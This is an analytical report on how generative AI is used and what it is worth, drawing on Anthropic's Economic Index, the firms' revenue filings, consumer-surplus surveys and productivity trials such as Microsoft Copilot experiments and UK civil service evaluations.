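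Firms can also use one form of AI heavily and another very little. In OpenAI's industry rankings, professional and scientific services led in both Codex adoption and intensity of API use. Arts and entertainment led in ChatGPT adoption, and manufacturing led in intensity of ChatGPT use.

### Claude's chat users still mostly collaborate

Anthropic's Economic Index measures the shift differently, by sorting conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation includes "directive" use, where the user hands over a complete task such as "Translate this document", and exchanges where the user only feeds back results and corrections. Augmentation includes requests to explain something or check the user's own work, and would probably include a long exchange about how to restructure a funding bid.

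| Claude chat, date of data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation overtook augmentation in chat for the first time in Anthropic's August 2025 figures, published that September, but the lead was gone three months later. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, had encouraged people to stay involved. It still saw a longer trend towards automation, because automation's share remained above its January 2025 level. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

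Changes of a few percentage points may mean little. When Anthropic reran the August 2025 data with an older version of Claude as the classifier, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the fall between August and November. The rise in directive use from 27% to 39% is better supported, because directive use still rose significantly under the older classifier and did so across many occupations.

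Chat can also become more collaborative when users move delegated work elsewhere. In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that coding was moving from chat to its API traffic, which includes Claude Code. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% in chat. If a programmer used to paste broken code into chat with the words "fix this" and now gives that job to Claude Code, the remaining chats will look more collaborative, even though the programmer delegates as much as before.

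Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more, but in the same edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely to use it in a directive way than newer users. They may have learned that going back and forth gets better results. They may also be the people most likely to have moved their routine jobs to an agent. The chat figures alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

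### The fall in API automation

API traffic started out far more automated than chat. In the August 2025 data, Anthropic classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was the main pattern in 97% of the API tasks it studied, compared with 47% of chat tasks. By November 2025, office and administrative work had risen by three percentage points to 13% of API records, which Anthropic took as a sign that firms were automating tasks such as managing email and processing documents.

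API automation then "decreased sharply" in the February 2026 data, according to Anthropic's March edition. The report gives no direct cause, but it describes a change in the traffic. Claude Code had grown to make up a large share of the sampled API records, and it splits a coding job into many small calls, which the classifier treats as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall to the way Anthropic classifies workflows, so it may not mean that businesses had begun to bring people back into automated processes.

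The report also shows that augmentation in API traffic rose only slightly, which supports that reading. If automation fell sharply at the same time, the share of records that fit neither category must have grown, as one would expect if software had split long jobs into fragments. A call that only reads one file doesn't show whether a person delegated the whole job or steered it throughout.

Ordinary pipelines weren't clearly declining either. Sales outreach, such as researching prospects and drafting cold emails, and trading operations, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments, are both automated work, and each at least doubled its share of API traffic between November and February. The fall in measured automation is therefore weak evidence that firms are automating less. Anthropic publishes shares, not volumes, so its figures also can't show how fast pipelines are growing or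 how large they are compared with chat.

### More autonomy for the same kind of output

The June 2026 edition of the Index avoids some of these problems by comparing whole sessions that produced the same type of output. A classifier scored how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 for no autonomy to 5 for extreme autonomy. Anthropic found higher scores in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 output types. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and snippets of code, and averaged 0.37 points across all sessions. About two thirds of that average difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from Claude Code users asking for different things.

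For some outputs, this seemingly small gap on a five-point scale reflects a drastic change in working habits. Claude Code users, for example, got blog posts from a single prompt. Claude Code's stronger models can't explain the whole gap, because the difference was still 0.26 points among sessions that ran on the mid-range Sonnet.

This comparison doesn't prove that using Claude Code makes people delegate, because people who want to stay involved in every paragraph will probably choose the chat window, while those who just want the post finished may choose the agent. The comparison also groups chat with Cowork, which is itself an agent, so the difference is probably smaller than it would be with chat alone.

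Usage figures from autumn 2026 are scarce. The Codex study and *Enterprise signals* both end in June, and Anthropic last updated its Index on 26 June. The most recent figure is from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked.

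## Where does the money go, and what is free use worth?

If agents now write most of the text in organisations, customers' bills should reflect it. Outsiders could hardly check this while the leading AI companies were private, because the public learned about their finances only from leaks and executives' remarks. That changed on 26 October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares on the stock market.

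Accounts can't put a value on free use, so for that the best evidence is a series of surveys on consumer surplus.

### Anthropic earns most of its money by the token

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. In the notes to its accounts it divides this income by how customers pay. Usage-based customers pay for the tokens they consume, much as a household pays for metered water, while subscribers pay a fixed price. The Chinese financial news site behind 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* gives these figures from the prospectus:

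| Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-based | $3.8 billion (83%) | $13.1 billion (80%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.8 billion (17%) | $3.2 billion (20%) |

Subscription revenue grew slightly relative to metered revenue in 2026, while agents were spreading quickly. If metered revenue came from agents and subscription revenue from chat, we would expect metered revenue to have grown faster.

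A small number of large customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each, which is close to the annual cost of a $20-a-month plan. Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that only 950 customers had passed the $100,000 mark a year earlier.

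Anthropic also compared spending within Claude Enterprise, a plan it sells to organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, users who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or less than about $1,500 a month. In a firm with 100 people in each group, the five heaviest Claude Code users would bring Anthropic about as much revenue as the 100 people who don't use it.

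That comparison is between the extreme of one group and the average of the other. It doesn't show what the typical Claude Code user spends, which may be only a little more than $75. But it is consistent with OpenAI's token records, where a few heavy users of agents use more tokens than a large number of people who chat.

### Why the split in billing isn't a split between chat and agents

Many of Anthropic's metered customers build their own products. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives examples such as a retailer's customer-service bot and an advertising company's campaign assistant. A shopper who asks the bot about a late parcel is having a conversation, but the retailer pays for it by the token. Metered revenue therefore includes an unknown amount from chat.

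Subscriptions include an unknown amount of agent use. They cover the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations, which Anthropic doesn't report separately. In September 2026 it also began merging its office agent, Cowork, with its chat product. A subscriber can now ask a question about a budget and have Claude rebuild the spreadsheet in the same conversation. One fee pays for both, so there is no way to divide it accurately between chat and agent use.

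The way companies charge also affects the ranking. Someone on a $20 plan pays the same whether they use it to get through a custody dispute or to ask for two recipes, while the bill for a metered agent rises with every failed test and every file it reads. Metered revenue therefore partly reflects the number of tokens used, so it shares some of the faults of token counts as a measure of value.

Free use hardly appears as income. Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users under sales and marketing, which totaled $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 23% of revenue. That total also includes advertising, staff and partner fees, so free use cost less than the full amount.

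Anthropic has a business reason to count free use as a marketing cost. It told investors that Claude had spread largely through developers and other professionals who started using it themselves and then pressed for it at work. It also warned that rivals with stronger consumer products could win the users through whom company adoption starts. General chat therefore probably helped to sell some of the metered use, though we can't tell how much from the accounts. If a programmer first tried the free version at home and their employer later signed a large contract, the accounts would record the free use as a marketing cost and the employer as a metered customer.

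### OpenAI reaches far more people for similar revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. An annualised figure scales revenue from a short period, perhaps a month, up to a year. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own.

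OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud company such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods are legal, but the choice matters a good deal because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualised revenue was almost $70 billion in September.

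Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about $67 billion at an annual rate, so in early autumn Anthropic was taking in roughly as much as OpenAI, but with a much smaller American audience. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* predicted that 30% of American internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026 and 5.4% would use Claude, less than a fifth as many.

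OpenAI's revenue has also been shifting toward enterprise customers. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said that they now supplied more than half of it. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, reports that enterprise sales had overtaken the consumer business after a strong third quarter. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, found that consumer revenue grew too, with OpenAI adding more of it in that quarter than in the whole of 2025.

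OpenAI's executives talk about enterprise and consumer revenue but have given no current split between ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Enterprise revenue can't be used to measure deep integration, because it includes ordinary ChatGPT seats that employers buy for staff who only ask questions, while consumer revenue includes individuals who pay mainly for Codex. Business customers supply only somewhat more than half of revenue, so chat could earn OpenAI more than deep integration does, or much less.

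Faisal reports that about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, and OpenAI has begun to earn advertising revenue from the rest. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put that revenue at an annualised $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that this peak may not last. These rates amount to about $2 to $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. A single useful answer about a tenancy or a tax form is probably worth more than that to a free user.

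OpenAI's income affects what it builds next. In a December memo, Brockman told staff that the company would now judge itself by revenue instead of by its mostly non-paying audience (Neely, 2026, *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*). The free and cheap plans will stay, but some new capabilities will go first to customers who can pay for them.

### How economists arrived at $97 billion

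Individual Americans pay very little for AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million consumers to estimate that about 2.9% were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. If 2.9% of the roughly 260 million American adults each paid $30 a month, they would spend about $2.7 billion a year. The true total may be higher, since a few people pay for expensive plans and some subscriptions bought through app stores may be hard to identify in card records.

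The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. The figures come from a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

The estimate starts from users' responses to the offers described earlier, in which they were offered a randomly chosen payment to go a month without AI tools. Because the amounts were random, the groups offered different amounts are comparable. In slides by Collis, 55.9% of users refused $1, 42.1% refused $20 and 12.2% refused $400.

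These shares can be used to calculate the average value per user. Between $100 and $101, about 28% of users still refuse to give up their AI, so that dollar adds about 28 cents to the average. Adding up the contributions from every dollar gives the area under the demand curve, which is the integral of S(p) from zero upwards, where S(p) is the share of users who refuse a payment of p dollars.

Joining the points in the slides with straight lines, starting from 100% at zero and stopping at $400, reproduces Collis's average of $98 a month. The economists may have fitted the curve differently, but the reconstruction shows where the money comes from:

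| Payment offered | Share refusing, from start to end of the range | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 100% to 42.1% | $9.50 |
| $20 to $55 | 42.1% to 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $55 to $150 | 28.4% to 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $150 to $400 | 27.5% to 12.2% | $49.60 |

Collis then multiplied $98 by 12 months and by 82.3 million American users to get $97 billion. He added that about 93% of the gains went to consumers. That share is $97 billion divided by $104 billion, which is the $97 billion plus the $7 billion in revenue. This calculation counts all revenue as gain to the sellers and ignores their costs.

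Newer surveys suggest a larger benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the American total rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $172 billion in March 2026, as the average value rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the number of adult users from 98 million to 115 million. Collis used the same $98 average for 2024, so the $97 billion total for that year seems to combine 2024 users with a value measured the following summer. If people valued the weaker chatbots of 2024 less, $97 billion is too high.

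### Who holds the benefit

Most users value AI at far less than the average. In July 2025, the median user would have given it up for a month in exchange for $3.40. By March 2026, that amount had risen to $11.40. The newer median comes to about $137 a year, while the average is nearly $1,500.

By the reconstruction above, the 27.5% of users who refused $150 accounted for about 93% of the total surplus, so the surplus is concentrated, much like tokens and revenue. The survey is compatible with the claims that chat benefits a huge number of people a little and that it has produced $172 billion of benefit, but the two claims are mostly about different people.

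These figures don't show what that quarter of users do with AI. Some may be students, carers or people managing a long illness. Others may be programmers, for whom losing "all AI tools" would include losing Claude Code. The question names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and by March 2026 several of those brands included agents. Some of the $172 billion must also come from use at work, such as by freelancers who fear a month of slower work without AI. The estimate therefore covers more than general chat, and adding it to workplace gains would count some benefits twice.

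### How far can the method be trusted?

Brynjolfsson and Collis had already used the method on other free services, in work going back to *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018). When the researchers valued Facebook, participants who took the money risked actually losing access, as slides by Brynjolfsson (2025) explain. Economists call this design "incentive compatible", because a person who misstates their price may end up with a deal they don't want.

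The AI question is hypothetical, so respondents lose nothing by refusing $150, and they may refuse because they dislike the question or weren't paying attention. One result in the slides suggests this. Raising the offer from $55 to $150 reduced the share of refusals by less than one percentage point, which is odd if people were weighing the money against a month of chatbot use. If 5% of users would refuse any offer for reasons unrelated to the value of AI, they would account for $20 of the average, or about a fifth.

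The cap on the offers pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. An experiment with real stakes would settle some of this, but the promise to give up AI would be hard to enforce. Researchers can check whether someone has logged in to Facebook, but they can't easily tell whether someone who promised to give up all AI has opened a chatbot in a private browser window.

Answers also depend on what people would use instead. The question is about losing every AI tool at once, so users would have to fall back on web search, books, friends or paying a professional. Losing only ChatGPT would matter much less, because they could switch to Gemini. Egan and colleagues found that consumers had much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall, and that annual retention was only 20% to 45% across the major services. So the $172 billion is a value for chatbots as a category, and no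 single company could charge anything like it. Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will let consumers keep a large share of the surplus unless one company's models become much better than the rest.

The length of the ban also affects the answers. A month without AI may seem a small loss to someone who can put off rewriting a CV, but a large one to someone who has no time to find a good tutor to replace the chatbot. Respondents also picture giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might demand $300 for a month without it mainly because her classmates would still have it, and she might hardly mind if the whole class lost access. Some of the surplus may therefore come from keeping up with others, in which case adding up individual answers would overstate the total gain.

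The surveys measure how much money people would accept to give something up, which is usually more than they would pay to get it, because people feel losses more strongly than gains and because income limits only what they can pay. The gap looks very large for AI. In Collis's slides, 42.1% of users refused $20 to go a month without AI, yet only 2.9% of American consumers pay for it.

More simply, most of that gap exists because people who decline a ChatGPT subscription can still use the free version. They are turning down only the paid plan's better models and higher limits, so someone could value the free version at $100 a month and still not upgrade. Subscription payments therefore show what the upgrade is worth to people, but give only a low minimum estimate of the whole product's value. To measure willingness to pay for basic access, someone would have to take the free version away and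 see who paid to get it back.

Free use would be worth more than consumers pay for subscriptions even if the survey greatly overstated its value. If the true average in March 2026 had been a quarter of the survey's, the total value would have been $43 billion, about sixteen times the rough estimate of $2.7 billion for American subscriptions.

### What half an hour at home is worth

Converting these numbers into time also helps check whether they are plausible. For someone who values spare time at $20 an hour, the median answer of $11.40 equals about 34 minutes saved a month, and the average of $124.50 equals a little over six hours. The median seems plausible for someone who uses a chatbot for a few letters, recipes and repairs. The average would require heavy use, or benefits other than speed, such as a better decision about a mortgage.

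Free time is itself a benefit, so time saved at home has value even if it doesn't lead to more output. A parent who plans a week of meals in five minutes instead of forty gains the full thirty-five minutes, even if they spend them resting.

National accounts miss most of the value of free use and can record it as a loss. If a tenant who once paid a solicitor $200 for a letter now drafts an equally good one with ChatGPT, the tenant is $200 better off, but the solicitor's fee drops out of GDP. The surveys measure what users believe they gain, so a tenant who has unknowingly lost a claim through a chatbot's mistake would still put a high price on giving up the chatbot.

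Dollar values also depend on income. Egan and colleagues found that paid use was highest among younger and higher-income consumers. A well-paid person may want $150 to give up a chatbot, while someone behind on the rent would accept $30, even if both rely on it equally. A dollar total gives more weight to the well-paid person's answer.

### Comparing what people pay with what they gain

By the spring of 2026, chat had probably produced more total benefit for Americans than they were paying for AI of any kind, while metered use by businesses had become Anthropic's main source of revenue. Both can be true because the first is a measure of what chat is worth to its users and the second is a measure of what businesses pay. If a hospital pays Anthropic $1 million for an automated billing pipeline that saves it $3 million, Anthropic's accounts show the $1 million, but neither measure includes the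 hospital's $2 million gain. A fair comparison would require asking firms how much they would have to be paid to switch off their AI systems for a month.

Without such a survey, one can still calculate how much firms would have to gain to match the $172 billion chat surplus. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's metered sales ran at about $26 billion a year, so its customers would have needed to gain $6.60 beyond each dollar they spent. At the third quarter's pace, they would need only about $3.20, assuming metering still made up 80% of revenue. The comparison is crude because it sets one seller's customers worldwide against chatbot users in the United States and holds the chat surplus at its March level. But the required gain halved within months, so any lead chat has in total benefit could disappear quickly if firms get good value for their money.

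It is uncertain whether firms get their money's worth from AI, and revenue figures aren't enough to tell. Firms may be paying for trials that lead nowhere, or for use they never meant to buy. An AI consultant quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, though this is a single second-hand account. Anthropic itself estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, and some of what those customers gained probably came at other people's expense.

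Repeat spending is better evidence of value than a first purchase. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. The figure excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers. Firms that increase their spending this much probably find the tool useful, though some may still be testing it across more departments, and most can stop whenever they like. In Morningstar's interview *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst described the revenue as repeatable "but not necessarily contractual".

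Economy-wide evidence does little to settle whether most of AI's value comes from general chat or deep integration. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI model makers already accounted for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and the effect on national productivity appeared small.

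Falling prices make revenue an even worse guide to value. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If a firm moves the same work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's revenue from that work falls by about 40%, even though the firm gets just as much done.

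## How much do workers gain from a general assistant?

Experiments can show how much AI tools help a firm's staff, which its spending on AI can't. Since 2023, researchers have given AI assistants to randomly chosen professionals, consultants and small-business owners and compared them with others who had none, mostly leaving the rest of the work unchanged. The gains tend to be large on a single task but much smaller over a working week.

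### Experiments on single tasks

An early and much-cited study, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), assigned 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email, and gave half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated the quality of their work about 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most.

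*Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 management consultants. On 18 realistic consulting tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On a separate business problem, chosen because the model would probably get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

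Both experiments ended when people handed in their work. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The uneven impact of generative AI on entrepreneurial performance*, followed small-business owners in Kenya for months after giving some of them an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did about 8% to 10% worse.

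The Kenyan result is some evidence against the claim that general chat creates its value mainly through decision support. In the writing experiment, a weak writer could submit ChatGPT's text almost unchanged. But a baker who asks how to attract customers still has to pick a suggestion that suits her street and spend money on it. If she picks badly, she can end up worse off than if she had never asked.

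A newer experiment also found that gains depend heavily on the user. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) had people study a technical subject on their own, with either a chatbot or traditional materials. The chatbot raised average performance, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who would benefit, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the spread of results.

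Dell'Acqua's team later tested AI on work closer to everyday jobs. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders. The study randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a colleague from another function, and with or without AI. Evaluators rated the proposals of individuals with AI about as highly as those of two-person teams without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI.

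One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a co-author's account of the trial, reports that individuals with AI beat individuals without it by 0.37 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores normally vary. That would move a middling proposal up to about the 64th percentile, which is a good gain for a day's work, though ratings can't show whether any of the products would sell. Pairs without AI beat individuals without AI by only 0.24 standard deviations. Because a second person added so little, the result doesn't show that one person with AI can do the work of two. The AI mainly helped people come up with better ideas and did less to help them choose the best ones.

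### Six months with an assistant in the office suite

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs, is the lightest form of integration. It can search the emails and files its user is already allowed to open, but nobody has to redesign the work around it.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Microsoft's Copilot on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. They gave Copilot to a random half and followed both groups for six months using records from Microsoft's software. They could not see the content of emails or documents, so they measured time and quantity but not quality.

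Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers with Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours, or about 15 minutes a working day. They replied to as many conversations as before, and a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found no sign that they were neglecting their work.

The trial's best-known figure is larger, a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time, for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average effect of receiving a licence by the share of workers whom the licence had turned into regular users. The two estimates imply that this share was about 36% (1.29 hours divided by 3.56). They used this method because regular users may differ from other workers in other ways, which would make a direct comparison misleading. The method credits the whole saving to regular users,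 so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved a few minutes.

Little else changed. People used Copilot most in Teams, where it can summarise a meeting, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They didn't complete significantly more documents. Documents with several contributors took about nine days to finish instead of twelve, but those with a single author took no less time.

Dillon and colleagues think the need for coordination explains this pattern. A worker can change how she clears her inbox without asking anyone, but shortening the weekly team meeting requires her colleagues to agree. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Effects did not differ significantly for people with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of coworkers had a licence on average. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if a whole department got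 the tool at once.

How much workers use the assistant also seems to depend heavily on their employer. At the firm with the lowest use, workers with licences used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks, compared with 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained over five times as much of the variation in use as their industry did. Training or managers' attitudes may account for the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either.

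Most of the research team worked for Microsoft, whose marketing staff recruited the firms. That gives some reason to doubt the email result, but less reason to doubt the finding that output barely changed, because that finding does little to help Microsoft sell Copilot.

### Britain's Copilot trials

The British government's best-known figure for the time Copilot saves is 26 minutes a day per civil servant. It comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations over the last three months of 2024.

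This estimate comes from a survey rather than from timed work. Towards the end of the trial, staff chose a range for their average daily time saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Just 7,115 people answered, and they were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the past 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. The true figure is probably between that and the survey estimate, if people can estimate their own savings accurately.

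The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences in more detail. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

The department then corrected the diaries for two kinds of false saving. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the time they spent counted as a loss. Evaluators also timed six people with Copilot and five without it on four set tasks, and scored the quality of the results out of five.

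| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after correction | Timed session, with and without Copilot | Quality, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1 and 2 |

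The corrections make a big difference. Before them, generating images appeared to save 1.5 hours per task. After them, it lost half an hour, because people often didn't use the images or wouldn't have made them otherwise. The method may understate the benefits in some cases. If someone spends half an hour brainstorming with Copilot and wouldn't have brainstormed without it, the department counts a loss of half an hour, even if the session produces a good idea.

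In the timed sessions, people with Copilot made slides almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for slides made without it. The time saved can be misleading, because someone would have to spend time fixing the slides. The sessions involved too few people to be conclusive.

The two evaluations roughly agree on time saved. The department's corrected savings add up to about 610 hours for roughly 300 diaries, or 24 minutes per person per working day, compared with 26 minutes in the other evaluation. The department is often cited as having found no productivity gain. It found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on the question. Some users said they had spent the time on more strategic work, while others had attended training or gone for a walk at lunchtime.

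The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 other staff. After adjusting for people's jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This seems to be an average across eight routine tasks, not a daily total, because the estimates for searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) were higher. The licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. Nobody had surveyed staff before the trial, so some of the difference between the groups may have already existed.

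Many civil servants valued Copilot for reasons other than saving time. In the cross-government survey, 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodivergent staff were more satisfied with it than others. One employee with a hearing disability could now take a sip of water during a meeting without worrying about missing something.

A licence can also pay for itself without visibly changing a department's output. If it costs $30 a month and an hour of staff time is worth $50, it breaks even at 36 minutes of useful extra work a month. Someone who saves 26 minutes a day saves about nine hours a month, so only about 7% of that time needs to go to useful work. A trial of this size would be very unlikely to detect so small a gain.

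### What workers report across the economy

Surveys cover many more kinds of job than these trials, but they also rely on people's own estimates. Bick, Blandin and Deming run the main American series, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. They ask people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it, and they count people who didn't use it as saving nothing. By this measure, AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share had risen to 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, and that 39.2% of workers had used AI for their job in the past week.

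Dividing the hours saved by the share of users gives an average saving of about 5.6% per user, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. That is 27 minutes a day, very close to the British figure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) suggests a similar range. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, 25% reported saving less than an hour and 31% reported saving one to two hours.

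The time saved per user has hardly changed. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put it at 5.4% of users' hours early in the series. Almost all of the growth in the national total therefore came from more people using AI, even though the models had become far more capable. Newcomers may save less time than experienced users and so hold the average down. The survey may also miss some of the growth in savings, because its top answer, "more than 4 additional hours", puts someone who saves five hours a week in the same category as someone who saves twenty.

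Time savings within that top category may vary widely. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 33% used AI regularly and saved at least an hour a week. The 9% who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Even if everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average across all workers would be about 58 minutes a week, compared with about 53 minutes in Bick and colleagues' survey. The true difference is presumably larger, since many people must save more than the minimum. However, Lazer and colleagues recruited people online and did not draw a random sample, so heavy computer users may be overrepresented.

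None of these surveys separates general chat from agents. In Lazer and colleagues' data, 74% of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs. Some of the workers who save a full day a week are probably programmers who use coding agents. So if people's answers are accurate, the surveys give an upper limit on the time that chat alone saves.

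### Can people tell how much time they save?

To estimate how much time AI saves them, workers have to imagine doing the same task without it, and they can get this badly wrong. In a trial by the research group METR, listed in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster.

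People may also forget to count the time they spend on corrections. In a 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers needed to make more than minor edits to about a third of AI outputs. If they counted this time, we would expect heavier editing to go with smaller reported savings, but Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the two.

Still, the self-reports are roughly consistent with better evidence. Microsoft's records show a saving of about 15 minutes a day on email alone, so 20 to 30 minutes across all tasks is plausible for people who use an assistant regularly. A Danish study on the Rochester list found a smaller average saving of 3%, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. An error of ten minutes either way could halve or double an estimate for a whole country, though it matters little for one person's opinion of Copilot.

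### Why tasks show larger gains than jobs

Much of the gap between a 40% gain in an experiment and a 2% gain across the workforce exists because workers use AI for a small share of their hours. According to the FRED Blog, American workers used generative AI in only 6.3% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Out of every 100 hours, they spent 6.3 on AI-assisted work that would otherwise have taken about 8.5, a cut of 26%, which is about the same as the consultants achieved. The work they did in the other 93.7 hours took as long as before.

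Experimenters also choose tasks that suit the tool and remove obstacles to using it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomised experiment from 2026, loaded the report that participants had to analyse into the chat assistant in advance. An office worker has to notice that AI could help, find the right report, check whether she is allowed to upload it, and perhaps explain to the assistant why last year's figures are missing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did so.

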